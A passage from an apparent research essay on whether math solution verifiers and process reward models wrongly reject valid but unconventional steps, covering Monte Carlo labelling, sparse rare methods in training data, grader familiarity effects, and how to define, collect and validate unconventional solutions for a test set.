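A verifier that rejects every unconventional step scores less than two points lower than one that treats all valid steps alike. If its true negative rate (TNR) also rose from 70% to 72.8%, its score would not fall.

The effect of these rejections is much easier to see in whole solutions. If errors are independent, the verifier with the 40% rate accepts a standard ten-step solution with probability 0.97¹⁰, or 74%. It accepts a ten-step solution with two unconventional steps with probability 0.97⁸ × 0.6², or 28%. If both steps use the same technique and the verifier always accepts or rejects them together, the second figure rises to 47%, still far below 74%. The share of solutions affected can also be larger than the share of steps that are unconventional.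 At two per solution, the 50 unconventional steps would make up 5% of all steps in the test but affect 25 of its 100 ten-step solutions.

A published average gives very little information about the FNR on unconventional steps. If unconventional steps make up 5% of valid steps (w = 5%), an overall FNR of 4.85% is compatible with any FNR from 0% to 97% on them. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 rejected 61 of 1,080 valid steps. If 5% of those valid steps were unconventional, GPT-5 could have rejected anywhere from none to all 54 of them.

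### Labels that depend on what another model can finish

The arithmetic shows that a high FNR on unusual steps could go unnoticed, but it doesn't establish that the FNR is high. One reason to expect a high FNR is that training steps are commonly labelled by Monte Carlo estimation, in which a model finishes the solution K times from a given step. The step's soft label is the share of those continuations that reach the known answer, and its hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise.

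If the model has a chance p of finishing correctly from a valid step, and the attempts are independent, the hard label is wrong with probability

(1 − p)ᴷ

With eight attempts, a common choice, the chance that all of them fail is below 0.1% when each attempt's chance of success, p, is 60%, but it is 43% when p is 10% and 66% when p is 5%. Hard labels are therefore reliable for a technique that the model handles fairly well, such as the matrix route in the earlier invented example, but often wrong for one it can hardly use. Soft labels are lower in both cases.

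A wrong label can also remove valid steps from the training data. When Zhang and colleagues built their Monte Carlo dataset, they deleted every step after the first one labelled incorrect. If a step that introduces an unusual idea is wrongly labelled incorrect, the PRM is never trained on the later steps that use the idea.

To separate the effect of the labels from that of the solutions, they also trained two PRMs on the same 860,000 solutions, one with Monte Carlo labels and the other with labels from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. For comparison, they trained PRMs on human labels from PRM800K and on the public Math-Shepherd data, which also uses Monte Carlo estimation. The table gives the percentage of correct ProcessBench solutions that each PRM rejected. The last column gives the share of first errors it located on OlympiadBench.

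| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Errors located, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, same solutions | 8.8 | 28.1 | 58.7 | 45.6 | 12.7 |
| Language model, same solutions | 1.0 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 24.7 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 4.7 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 13.7 | 35.7 |
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd) | 4.1 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 7.4 |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence that Monte Carlo labels cause false rejections. Switching to Monte Carlo labels on the same solutions raised the rejection rate on OlympiadBench from 2.9% to 58.7%, and the PRM also located fewer errors. In an earlier trial with a larger Monte Carlo dataset, the rejection rate was 72.0% with hard labels and 70.8% with soft ones. The similar rates are a little surprising because hard labels should be more forgiving, but the model may often have almost no chance of finishing olympiad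 problems.

The effect varies, though. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data rejected only 6.2% of correct OlympiadBench solutions, but mainly because it accepted nearly everything. The two Monte Carlo datasets differ in size, in their solutions and in the models that wrote the continuations, so it is hard to tell which difference matters.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard Monte Carlo labels with the human labels in PRM800K. They generated the continuations with each of seven Qwen models, and the labels matched the human ones on only 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. Model size helped little; a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model and its 7-billion-parameter counterpart both reached 66.5%.

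Those figures combine valid steps labelled bad with invalid steps labelled good, and the second kind of error was certainly common. Xie and colleagues used a language model to find continuations that reached the right answer only by correcting the step being labelled, and counted them as failures. Counting them as failures can only lower a step's label, and it raised agreement with the human labels for all seven models, in one case from 61.0% to 68.2%.

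In one example, a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels gave 40.3 out of 100 to a step that correctly converted 212 in base 3 to 23, and between 67 and 93 to the other steps. The conversion is routine, so Monte Carlo labels can lead to false rejections of ordinary steps too.

To deal with the remaining noise, Xie and colleagues retrained the PRM in stages. Whenever its score for a step differed from the label by more than a set amount, they replaced the label with the score. Together with the earlier correction, this raised the average F1 on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 57.4. Almost all of the improvement on OlympiadBench came from catching errors. The share of errors the PRM located there rose from 12.6% to 35.8%, but the share of correct solutions it rejected fell only from 39.9% to 39.5%. On Omni-MATH, the share of correct solutions rejected fell from 45.4% to 38.1%.

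Both corrections could penalize valid steps that use rare methods. A model that can't continue a matrix argument may abandon it and start again with the usual method, and the language model may misclassify this as correcting an error. Retraining could also replace a correct label with a wrong one. Suppose a valid step has the correct label of 1, but the PRM was trained on few similar steps and scores it 0.4. The gap exceeds the first threshold of 0.3, so the label drops to 0.4. The published results cannot show whether either problem occurs.

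### Few rare methods to learn from

Even perfect labels would not help a PRM much with techniques that are rare in its training data. Developers often sample training solutions from language models, which tend to reuse the same techniques. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) sampled four solutions per problem from each of a range of models, using 119 problems that humans had solved with at least three different techniques. On average, a model's correct solutions covered only 1.78 techniques per problem.

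Petrov and colleagues also found that 31% of human solutions used a technique that appeared in no model-written solution, and that 24% of correct model-written solutions used one that appeared in no human solution. They caution that their collection of human solutions is incomplete, so the 24% are not necessarily new mathematics. Still, a verifier trained on one source will probably meet unfamiliar methods in the other. Training sets may be even narrower than these figures suggest, since Zhang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both took their solutions only from Qwen models.

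Cleaning the data can remove more of the rare methods. Zhang and colleagues improved their PRM by keeping only the solutions for which the Monte Carlo labels and a language model agreed on where the error was, which left about 40% of the data. If the Monte Carlo label marks a valid but unusual step as wrong and the language model accepts it, this filter drops the whole solution. The PRM then avoids a wrong label but has one fewer example of the method.

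Training data can also underrepresent unusual proofs when developers add valid examples on purpose. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, trained a verifier on about 2,000 expert-annotated proofs of university-level mathematics. Most of the proofs were flawed, and the researchers worried that this would bias the verifier towards rejection. They had models repair flawed proofs and added about 1,200 repaired proofs, all of which strong models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 had accepted. On the benchmark that accompanies the verifier, both of those models reject more than a fifth of valid proofs. If they reject unusual proofs more often than conventional ones, the added examples will include too few unusual proofs.

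### Whether the author of a solution matters

All of this makes a higher FNR on unconventional steps plausible, but a direct test would have to run the same verifier on common and rare methods for the same problems. Most of the evidence compares solutions by author rather than by method.

Pandit and colleagues compared how verifiers judged steps written by different models on Hard2Verify. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 7.1% of its own correct steps but 14.9% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 also accepted its own correct steps more often, but its acceptance rate varied less. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted most steps regardless of which model wrote them.

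Gemini 2.5 Pro may find its own way of reasoning easier to follow, but the two models' correct steps also differ in other ways. GPT-5 solved more problems completely, so more of its correct steps may come from the difficult later parts of a solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also worst at catching errors in its own answers, so it may be more lenient towards them in general. GPT-5, too, had the most trouble finding errors in Gemini's answers, so something about the way they are written may make their errors hard to spot. All of these explanations could hold even if GPT-5 did not use rarer methods.

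Other results on authorship are mixed. In *QEDBench*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had seven language models grade more than 1,300 university-level proofs from five models, one of which was also a grader, and compared the scores with human experts' scores. After controlling for proof quality and each grader's overall strictness, they found that models gave almost no advantage to proofs from their own family, with estimated effects from −0.014 to +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. These are average effects on scores, so they could miss a difference confined to valid proofs.

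*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes ProofGrader, a grader built on OpenAI's o3 model. Its error rate was highest, at 28.9%, on o3's own solutions, which should be the most familiar to it. Many of the errors examined in detail were scores that were too high, so familiarity may make a grader more generous without making it more accurate.

The most systematic study of similarity supports that idea, but only for wrong answers. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 12 models check one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, logic, science and other subjects. They measured how similar two models' solutions were by converting the text into numerical vectors and comparing them. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions were more similar to their own. They also accepted more wrong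 answers when the solver's text was more predictable to them.

Lu and colleagues report that the false negative rate (FNR) falls as verifiers get larger and after training on reasoning, but they draw no conclusion about how it varies with the similarity between solver and verifier. Their result for wrong answers doesn't settle this, because it has two possible explanations. If similarity makes a verifier more lenient overall, the verifier should reject dissimilar correct solutions more often. But a verifier may also accept similar wrong answers because it would make the same mistakes, and then its treatment of correct solutions need not change. The vectors used to measure similarity also reflect wording and format, so two models can use the same method and still look dissimilar.

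### Reference solutions and unstated conventions

A verifier may also reject a valid solution because it differs from the reference. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 283 graduate-level science and engineering problems, some with two or three reference solutions that experts judged substantially different. The evaluation scores a model's steps by how well they match each reference and keeps the best score. The same solution often received very different scores depending on the reference.

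One problem about two rotating masses has two reference solutions. The first calculates the angular momentum of each mass directly, while the second uses the inertia tensor, a matrix that describes how mass is distributed. Two models reached the right answer, and each matched a different reference best. With only one reference, one of the models would have lost points for its choice of method. Only 72 of the 283 problems have a second reference, so valid solutions to the other 211 could still lose points this way.

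This kind of scoring measures resemblance to a reference solution, so a verifier that judges whether each step follows might not have the same weakness. The result is most relevant to verifiers that receive a reference solution in their prompt or were trained on labels made by comparing solutions with one.

*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler kind of verifier, which only decides whether a response agrees with a reference answer. In mathematics, the trained verifier xVerify-9B-C was right 83.0% of the time but accepted only 54.1% of the correct responses. The acceptance rate may really be 64.9%, because the rates for the largest and smallest xVerify models appear to be swapped between two of the tables. The published percentages are consistent with 362 correct responses among roughly 1,000. If so, at least 127 of the verifier's roughly 170 errors were rejections of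 correct responses.

This is a real example of respectable accuracy hiding a high FNR, but it is weaker evidence about how verifiers treat unusual reasoning. The same verifier accepted more than 90% of correct responses in the other three subjects. Li and colleagues suggest that trained verifiers struggle with valid variants of an answer, but answers can differ in form even when the method is the same. In addition, a single model, QwQ-32B, wrote every response.

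A valid proof can be unfamiliar to a verifier because it relies on conventions that experts leave unstated. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested several verifiers on 21 research-level proofs, 11 of them valid. The standard language-model verifiers repeatedly rejected some of the valid proofs, reporting gaps that did not exist or objecting to ordinary notation that the proofs had not defined. A stricter system that checks each step accepted eight of the 11 and stalled on the other three, also because of unstated conventions. It accepted one of those three after receiving a reference solution and the problem's initial conditions. Eleven valid proofs are too few to give a reliable rejection rate.

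### Whether graders penalise departures from standard proofs

QEDBench comes closest to claiming that graders reject valid proofs because the method is unusual. Gonzalez and colleagues told their 48 experts to give full credit to any complete proof, even if it took a different route from the reference. DeepSeek-V3 failed 12.3% of the proofs that passed by the experts' standard, the highest rate of the seven graders. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute this to a failure to generalise beyond standard proof templates, but this is a hypothesis because they did not publish a separate rate for proofs that depart from those templates. They also acknowledge that their labels may undercount valid non-standard proofs.

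An overall pass rate can be misleading. The same grader, DeepSeek-V3, passed 72.2% of all proofs, the closest of any grader to the experts' 67.7%, but it passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts failed. False rejections made up about 8% of all proofs and false acceptances about 13%, so they largely cancelled out in the total.

The results by field do not fit a simple link between unfamiliarity and rejection. In complex analysis, where Gonzalez and colleagues say proofs often follow a set procedure, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 graded much more harshly than the experts. Gonzalez and colleagues think the models marked proofs down for omitting derivations that experts consider too obvious to write out. In combinatorics, where proofs more often need an original construction, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max gave scores that were too high by an average of 0.36 and 0.30, respectively.

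Part of this contrast may come from the scoring scale, which leaves a grader little room to overrate good proofs or underrate bad ones. Models solved far more problems in complex analysis than in combinatorics, so average differences in score would make graders look harsher in complex analysis and more generous in combinatorics even if they were equally inaccurate in both fields. Comparing only the valid proofs in each field would avoid the problem.

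Petrov and colleagues' data could support a more direct test, because they have already grouped solutions by technique. Before grouping, they used a language model to filter out wrong or incomplete solutions. They checked the filter on 200 solutions and found it 93.5% accurate, which means 13 mistakes. That figure doesn't show how many of the mistakes were valid solutions rejected and how many were flawed solutions accepted. If the filter is stricter with unusual methods, it removed some valid solutions before grouping, and the 24% of correct solutions outside the human groups is an underestimate.

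### How verifiers can be too lenient and too strict at once

Much of the evidence on verifiers suggests the opposite problem, that they accept invalid reasoning, as the weaker critics did on Hard2Verify. Kong and colleagues found the same tendency in several newer models tested on 888 expert-labeled proofs.

| Verifier | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 21.1% | 26.7% |
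| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 51.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 62.1% |

Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which another verifier had given inconsistent verdicts, so verifiers probably misjudge ordinary proofs less often, whether valid or invalid. But of the 11 verifier settings they tested, those that caught more than 60% of the invalid proofs all rejected at least 17% of the valid ones, while the rest rejected less than 9%. Kong and colleagues suggest that the stronger models may penalise minor issues. False rejection may therefore become a bigger problem as developers make verifiers better at catching errors.

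A verifier that accepts too many invalid steps can still have a high FNR on unusual steps, because FPR is calculated over invalid steps and FNR over valid ones. The verifier in the opening example could accept 60% of all invalid steps and still reject 40% of the valid unconventional ones. Its benchmark FNR would be 4.85% and its FPR 60%, and most readers would conclude that it needs to be stricter.

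Both errors could have the same cause. If a verifier relies partly on how closely a step resembles familiar solutions, it will accept flawed steps that look familiar and reject valid ones that don't. The results on research-level proofs are consistent with this explanation. The same standard verifiers that flagged valid proofs over notation missed all the flaws planted in the invalid proofs, which looked formally rigorous.

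However, verifiers are more likely to accept some unusual arguments because of how they look. Pandit and colleagues describe an olympiad solution that used Weyl's equidistribution theorem, a result about how the multiples of an irrational number spread out, but skipped one of the cases. The verifier Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step. ProofGrader also gave too much credit to sophisticated but incorrect arguments, such as an elaborate proof that never checked whether its paths crossed. Advanced methods can therefore make a verifier either more or less likely to accept an argument, so a rare technique does not necessarily raise the FNR.

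Some remedies for leniency would widen any gap between the acceptance rates for valid standard and unconventional proofs. Kong and colleagues' pipeline runs its verifier eight times and accepts a proof only if all eight runs do. If a single run accepted 97% of valid standard proofs and 80% of valid unconventional ones, and the runs were independent, the pipeline would accept 78% of the standard proofs and only 17% of the unconventional ones. Real runs of the same model tend to agree, so the gap would be smaller. Kong and colleagues also designed the pipeline to handle proofs that depart from the reference, and it reached an F1 of 82.1 on held-out proofs, well above GPT-5.5's score. But if few of those proofs were unconventional, its errors on those would barely affect the score.

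## Choosing and collecting unconventional solutions

To measure the FNR on unconventional steps, a tester first needs a rule for identifying them. The rule could use the rarity of the technique among solutions to the same problem, distance from the reference solution, low probability under a language model, or an expert's rating. These criteria can classify the same solution differently, and some depend more on wording than on method.

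### Four possible definitions

Rarity is the criterion closest to the definition used so far. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Rewarding the Rare* to train models to find less common solutions. They sampled eight solutions per problem, had a language model group them by overall strategy, and gave correct solutions in small groups more weight. Eight samples may be enough for training, but are too few to establish that a technique is rare. A technique used in 30% of solutions will appear exactly once in eight samples about 20% of the time.

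Distance from the reference solution is easy to compute. One simple version, among those that *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) analyses, counts pairs of neighbouring words:

d = 1 − (word pairs in both texts) / (word pairs in either text)

"The roots are 2 and 3" and "So x equals 2 or 3" make the same claim but have no word pairs in common, so their distance is 1, the maximum. *PLDiv* (2026) likewise reports that superficial paraphrase distorts measures based on wording.

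Embeddings, the numerical vectors that Lu and colleagues compared, have a similar weakness, which Hu and colleagues illustrate with x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Two solutions that both use the quadratic formula may look different because one simplifies the square root in stages and the other does it at once. A solution that factors the equation into (x − 2)(x − 3) actually uses a different method.

*Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) removes much of the effect of wording by having a model summarise each solution as a list of core steps. It then matches each step in the shorter list to the closest step in the longer one and averages the distances. This measure can miss unconventional solutions. A solution that contains all the usual steps plus one unusual step will be at a distance of about zero from the usual solution, because every step in the shorter list has a match.

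Any distance also depends on the choice of reference solution. If the official solution is a clever shortcut, ordinary solutions will be far from it. More references would help, but they are often hard to find. In the benchmark from *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces*, only one of the 30 mathematics problems has a second reference solution.

Low probability under a language model is also sensitive to wording. Suppose 90% of a model's solutions use one method, spread evenly over 100 wordings, and the other 10% use a second method that the model always words the same way. Each text using the common method has a probability of 0.9%, while the text using the rare method has a probability of 10%. The measure is also circular if the model is related to the verifier. If the verifier tends to reject text that is improbable under its underlying model, the tester will have selected the steps that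 the verifier is most likely to reject.

Experts can ignore wording, but they differ on what is usual. *Scoring Originality in Mathematical Problem-Solving* defines originality as going beyond routine classroom methods for the grade while remaining sound, a standard that depends on the classroom. Ratings can also become a matter of taste. Petrov and colleagues asked annotators which of two solutions was more elegant. Agreement was 89.0% among the authors but 72.7% between the authors and an outside annotator, although the outsider judged only 22 pairs. They had first tried rating each solution from 0 to 5 but found the results too noisy.

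Combining definitions in one score can produce contradictions. In *Mathematical creativity in generally gifted and mathematically excelling adolescents*, Leikin and Lev (2012) gave a solution 10 points for originality if fewer than 15% of the group produced it or if it was insight-based and unconventional. A solution got 0.1 points if at least 40% produced it or if it was a conventional algorithm. A textbook method that only 5% of a class remembered would therefore qualify for both 10 points and 0.1 points. A better approach is to use rarity as the definition and record an expert's opinion separately.

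### A rule to fix in advance

A workable rule is to sample 200 solutions to each problem, label them by technique, and call a technique unconventional if it appears in nine or fewer (under 5%). The 5% cutoff is a convention from creativity testing, where some scoring schemes credit a response as original if fewer than 5% of participants gave it (Forthmann, Paek and colleagues, 2020, *Scrutinizing the basis of originality in divergent thinking tests*).

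A problem in *Beyond Accuracy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the rule. A child has two red, three blue and four green cubes. How many different towers eight cubes high can the child build, leaving one cube out? The counts below are invented.

| Technique | How it reaches 1,260 | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases by the colour left out | 280 + 420 + 560 | 126 | 63% |
| Putting the leftover cube on top | Every tower extends to exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, so the number is 9!/(2! 3! 4!) | 62 | 31% |
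| Inclusion–exclusion | Take all 3⁸ colourings, subtract those with too many cubes of some colour, and add back the overlaps | 8 | 4% |
| Generating function | Multiply 8! by the coefficient of x⁸ in a product of three polynomials | 4 | 2% |

The rule makes the last two techniques unconventional. But Yang and colleagues treat generating functions as an algebraic version of the casework, and gave a model's inclusion–exclusion solution the same label as the casework. With their labels, the first, third and fourth rows would merge into one technique with 138 solutions, and no technique would be unconventional.

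Broad labels suit Yang and colleagues' question of how many different ideas a model has. Narrower labels seem better for testing a verifier, because inclusion–exclusion requires the verifier to check overlaps that never arise in the casework. If the labels are too narrow, though, every solution becomes unique. The labelling guide therefore has to specify which differences count, and reporting how the results change under broader labels is also worthwhile.

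Even with 200 samples, the counts are uncertain. A technique with a true frequency of 8% will fall below the cutoff about 4% of the time, and one with a true frequency of 3% will reach or exceed it about 8% of the time. A technique at exactly 5% is close to equally likely to land on either side. Forthmann and colleagues analysed the uses that 202 people suggested for everyday objects and concluded that samples of 100 to 200 were too small to estimate the rarity of individual responses precisely, especially the rarest ones. Applying a cutoff requires less precision than estimating rarity, but borderline techniques remain doubtful. A stricter rule would require three or fewer appearances, and a technique with a true frequency of 5% would meet it less than 1% of the time.

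Labelling errors may matter more than sampling error. Yang and colleagues had two language models label 924 solutions, and people reviewed the 184 on which the models disagreed. People also checked a sample on which the models agreed, and their strategy labels matched the models' in only 84.7% of cases. At that rate, about 30 of 200 labels would be in dispute, which is three times the cutoff. A person should therefore check every solution labelled as rare, along with a sample of the others in case the models have put a rare technique in a common group.

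The labels also depend on whether the model is given full solutions or summaries. Petrov and colleagues repeated their grouping by technique on smaller subsets of the solutions. The original and repeated groupings agreed on 88.6% of pairs of solutions when the model was given short summaries, compared with 79.4% for full texts. Summaries are therefore a sensible starting point, although consistent groups can still be wrong.

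If one model writes all 200 solutions, the rule will identify techniques that are rare for that model. It would be better to draw 40 solutions from each of five model families and to report the frequency among human solvers separately where it is known. Keeping every solution with the right final answer is safer than filtering the pool with another verifier, although Petrov and colleagues' filter seems to have removed few valid solutions. In its 13 known mistakes, the filter accepted ten incomplete solutions and wrongly rejected three solutions. But two of those three rejections involved a valid argument by analogy with an earlier part of the proof.

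The tester should write down the pool, the labelling guide and the cutoff before running any verifier. Otherwise the tester would be tempted to choose broad or narrow labels after seeing which gave the more striking FNR.

### Technique, route and representation

A solution can be unusual because it uses a rare technique in one step, puts ordinary steps in a rare order, or restates the problem in different terms. The tower problem can illustrate all three, but we would have to count how often a given version appears to know whether it is rare.

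| What is unusual | Example | Steps to mark as unconventional |
|---|---|---|
| A technique within a step | Counting the allowed colourings by inclusion–exclusion | Those that subtract colourings or add back overlaps |
| The order or route | Placing the green cubes first and deciding later which colour is left out: 70 × (4 + 6) + 56 × 10 = 1,260 | Those from the departure to the point where the usual route resumes |
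| The representation | Turning towers into terms of a polynomial | The translation, the work on the polynomial, and the translation back |

The matrix route described earlier belongs in the last row. Leikin and Lev count solutions as different if they use different representations, different theorems or properties within a field, or properties from different fields, but they have no separate category for order.

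Technique labels will miss some of these cases. Hu and colleagues told their model to ignore differences limited to sub-steps, so it would group a solution that follows a standard plan with the standard solutions even if one step used a rare technique. Yang and colleagues do not count a different computational order as a new strategy. A test of step-level verifiers therefore needs one label for each solution's route and another for any notable technique within a step. The tester can apply the same 5% cutoff to both labels.

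The FNR should be reported separately for each kind, since the likely causes differ. An unusual order may be hardest for a PRM that can't see later steps, while unfamiliarity seems a more likely cause of rejection when the technique is rare. When the route is unusual, every step may look ordinary on its own, so the solution-level rejection rate will often be easier to interpret than the step-level FNR.

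### Where to find unconventional solutions

Collections with several published solutions per problem are the easiest place to start. Ye, Gu and colleagues (2024) built CreativeMath from the website Art of Problem Solving for their paper *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems*. It has 6,469 competition problems, from middle-school to olympiad level, and 14,223 user-contributed solutions. Yang and colleagues used the same site and grouped the solutions to 80 problems into 217 strategies.

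These collections are good for finding techniques but poor for estimating how common each technique is. A contributor has little reason to post a method that is already on the page, so a technique that 1% of solvers use may be one of three listed solutions. Some entries are also near-duplicates, and Ye and colleagues note that later solutions often modify earlier ones. The tester can take candidate solutions from the site but should use the 200 sampled solutions to decide which are rare.

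Competition scripts avoid this problem because everyone attempts the same questions and common methods appear as often as people use them. But the scripts are harder to obtain, and contestants have similar training and limited time. Leikin and Lev's study of high-school students produced comparable frequencies, but the students were explicitly told to solve each problem in several ways, which probably made unusual methods more common than they would be in a competition.

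Another option is to show a model some known solutions and ask for a different one. Ye and colleagues did this with ten models on 400 CreativeMath problems. Gemini-1.5-Pro gave a correct and novel solution in 66.9% of attempts, compared with 30.1% for GPT-4o. Three language models judged the solutions by loose standards. A solution counted as correct if all three agreed that it led to the same result as the references. This is a weak test of the steps, especially for olympiad proof problems, where the result is given. One criterion for novelty was being significantly simpler or more complex than the references, so a padded version of the usual method could qualify.

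Ye and colleagues also report that about 95% of the novel solutions differed from every human solution in the collection. However, 246 of the 400 problems appear to have had only one human solution, which makes this figure less impressive. The later benchmark *CreativityPrism* (2025) uses very similar prompts, with the same test of the final result and the same criterion about complexity. Solutions from these two benchmarks and from PRMBench's multi-solution subset are candidates for a test set, but someone still has to check their steps.

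Yang and colleagues more strictly judged each strategy's validity separately from its answer. When they asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 for several distinct strategies, the models produced 50 valid ones that were missing from the human set. Of these, 36 were in combinatorics and probability, and only 11 were in geometry and number theory. By contrast, Petrov and colleagues found many of the unmatched model solutions in geometry and number theory. The two studies used different problems and labels, and one counted strategies while the other counted solutions. A collector therefore can't assume that one field will supply most of the unconventional solutions.

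Asking for variety also produces more incorrect solutions. When Petrov and colleagues asked models for several methods at once, the average number of distinct methods per problem rose from 1.78 to 2.39, but accuracy fell by a median of 11 percentage points. Naming a technique gives the tester more control. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 90.8% of such requests, though most of the other models did much worse. A solution may also mention the requested technique without relying on it. In nine of 100 cases, Petrov and colleagues' automated judge counted a technique as used when it had led to a dead end or played only a minor part.

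Older and foreign textbooks contain methods that were once standard or are still standard elsewhere. Double false position, for example, solves a linear equation from two guesses. For 3x + 5 = 26, guessing 5 gives a result that is 6 too low, and guessing 10 gives one that is 9 too high. The solution is (5 × 9 + 10 × 6)/(9 + 6) = 7. A current language model would probably subtract 5 and divide by 3. The notation and phrasing in these textbooks are often unfamiliar too, so a verifier may reject a solution for reasons unrelated to its method. Rewriting the solution in modern notation would remove most of this difference. Older texts may also leave out justification that a modern reader expects, which the rewritten version would have to supply.

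Recent AI solutions to open problems are attractive because their arguments can be new to everybody, and mathematicians or a proof assistant have checked some of them. But the 5% rule doesn't work if there are no other solutions to count. These proofs also tend to be long and difficult, so a verifier may reject a step because it is hard to follow, even if the technique is standard in the field. It is best to keep these proofs in a separate group and have experts rate how unusual each technique is, without claiming how often it is used.

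### Solutions the verifier may have seen

A famous clever solution may be in the verifier's training data. The verifier could then accept it because the text is familiar, and the measured FNR would underestimate the rate for unconventional steps in general. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their problems and solutions are public, which may have affected their results. The risk is at least as great for CreativeMath, which has been available since 2024 and comes from the same website.

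The 5% rule helps a little, since models that have memorised a famous solution may reproduce it often enough to push it over the threshold. But a solution in the training data can still be rare in the samples. Testers should record when each solution first appeared and compare that date with the verifier's training cutoff, if the developer has published one. Solutions written for the test and kept private until it is over are safer.

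Changing the numbers in a problem can also help, but it may break the method. In the tower problem, putting the leftover cube on top still works with different numbers of each colour, as long as exactly one cube is left over. If two are left over, the argument fails, because two cubes of different colours can go on top in two orders but two of the same colour in only one. Petrov and colleagues had this difficulty with an existing benchmark and removed about 60 rephrased problems because the original solution strategy didn't carry over easily.

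The techniques in these solutions need not be new to the verifier. A good verifier should be able to use generating functions, for example, but the particular solution should not be in its training data. One way to check for this is to compare the FNR on old public solutions and new private ones that use the same technique on problems of similar difficulty. If the FNR is much lower on the public solutions, contamination is a likely reason.

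### Choosing items without looking at the verdicts

The most serious mistake would be to collect unconventional steps by looking for ones that a verifier rejected. Suppose the verifier rejects 100 of 1,000 valid unconventional steps, so its FNR is 10%. If the tester takes all 100 rejected steps and adds 100 accepted ones for balance, the measured FNR is 50%. A tester who knows how many steps were in each group can correct this by weighting each accepted step in the sample as nine, which gives 100/(100 + 900), or 10%. Striking failures gathered from users come without these totals, so the same correction isn't possible.

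Using a different verifier to find the items reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because verifiers tend to make some of the same mistakes. If the verifier under test rejects 10% of all valid unconventional steps but 40% of those that another verifier also rejects, a test set made from the second verifier's rejections will give an FNR of 40%.

The pool of solutions used to define rarity can also introduce the bias. For one test, Petrov and colleagues kept only the techniques that GPT-OSS-120B had not used in its first attempt, to avoid trivial requests. They point out that this put GPT-OSS-120B at a disadvantage, and it had the lowest success rate of the 13 main models, at 21.6%. A verifier built on a model that supplied most of the 200 solutions would be at a similar disadvantage, because the test would consist of techniques that this model rarely uses. The tester can recalculate which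 techniques are rare without that model's solutions and see whether the FNR changes.

Discarding items can bias the result in the other direction. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* excluded problems on which its experts could not reach a stable consensus, which risks losing unusual arguments, as ProcessBench's discards do. The tester should record every candidate and the reason for each exclusion, and decide what to exclude without seeing any verifier's output. Known rejections can still help show which kinds of steps cause trouble, as long as they stay out of the set used to calculate the FNR.

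## Establishing that an unconventional step is valid

Before counting a rejection as a false negative, a tester has to establish that the rejected step is valid. This is the hardest part of the test, because whatever makes a step hard for the verifier can make it hard for an annotator too. Suppose a verifier rejects 30 of 100 valid unconventional steps, and annotators wrongly mark ten of those 30 as invalid. Those ten drop out of the calculation, and the measured false negative rate (FNR) falls from 30% to 20/90, or 22%. Labelling invalid steps as valid raises the measured FNR. If five of 100 steps labelled valid are invalid, a verifier that makes no mistakes will reject those five and appear to have an FNR of 5%.

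### Right answers with faulty steps

A correct final answer is the easiest sign of validity to check, but it doesn't prove that the steps are valid. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) examined 90 solutions that had the right answer but that a process evaluator had rejected. The evaluator was a small critic model that judged one step at a time. The researchers classified the first step it flagged in each solution.

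| What the flagged step contained | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A real error that the solution never corrected | 32 | 35.6% |
| A real error that the solution corrected later | 8 | 8.9% |
| Sound reasoning | 21 | 23.3% |
| A plan or a restatement of the problem | 17 | 18.9% |
| Text damaged by the division into steps | 12 | 13.3% |

Real errors accounted for 44.4% of the 90 rejected steps. One solution, for example, claimed that two circles do not meet at the origin, although both pass through it. A tester who took the right answer as proof of validity would have counted all 90 rejections as false negatives, but only 21 clearly concerned sound reasoning. Rejecting a harmless plan is also a mistake, but it reveals little about how the evaluator treats techniques. In one of the 12 damaged steps, two equations had run together, so testers should check how the solution was divided into steps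 before they judge anything else.

The 44.4% covers only solutions that one evaluator rejected, all written by a single model, so it is not a general error rate for solutions with right answers. The researchers also knew that the evaluator had flagged each step, which may have swayed their judgment.

Other methods examine the step more directly. The table lists them roughly from strongest to weakest.

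| Method | What it certifies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from its stated assumptions | Translating the step and checking the translation |
| Computer algebra or exhaustive check | A calculation, or a claim about finitely many cases | Writing the program |
| Planning problems with formal rules | Each action is allowed, and the plan reaches its goal | Encoding the rules once |
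| Independent experts | Several qualified readers found no error | Often more than an hour per reader for a hard solution |
| Indirect test | The solution helps a model solve similar problems | Related problems with known answers, and many model runs |

### Formal proof

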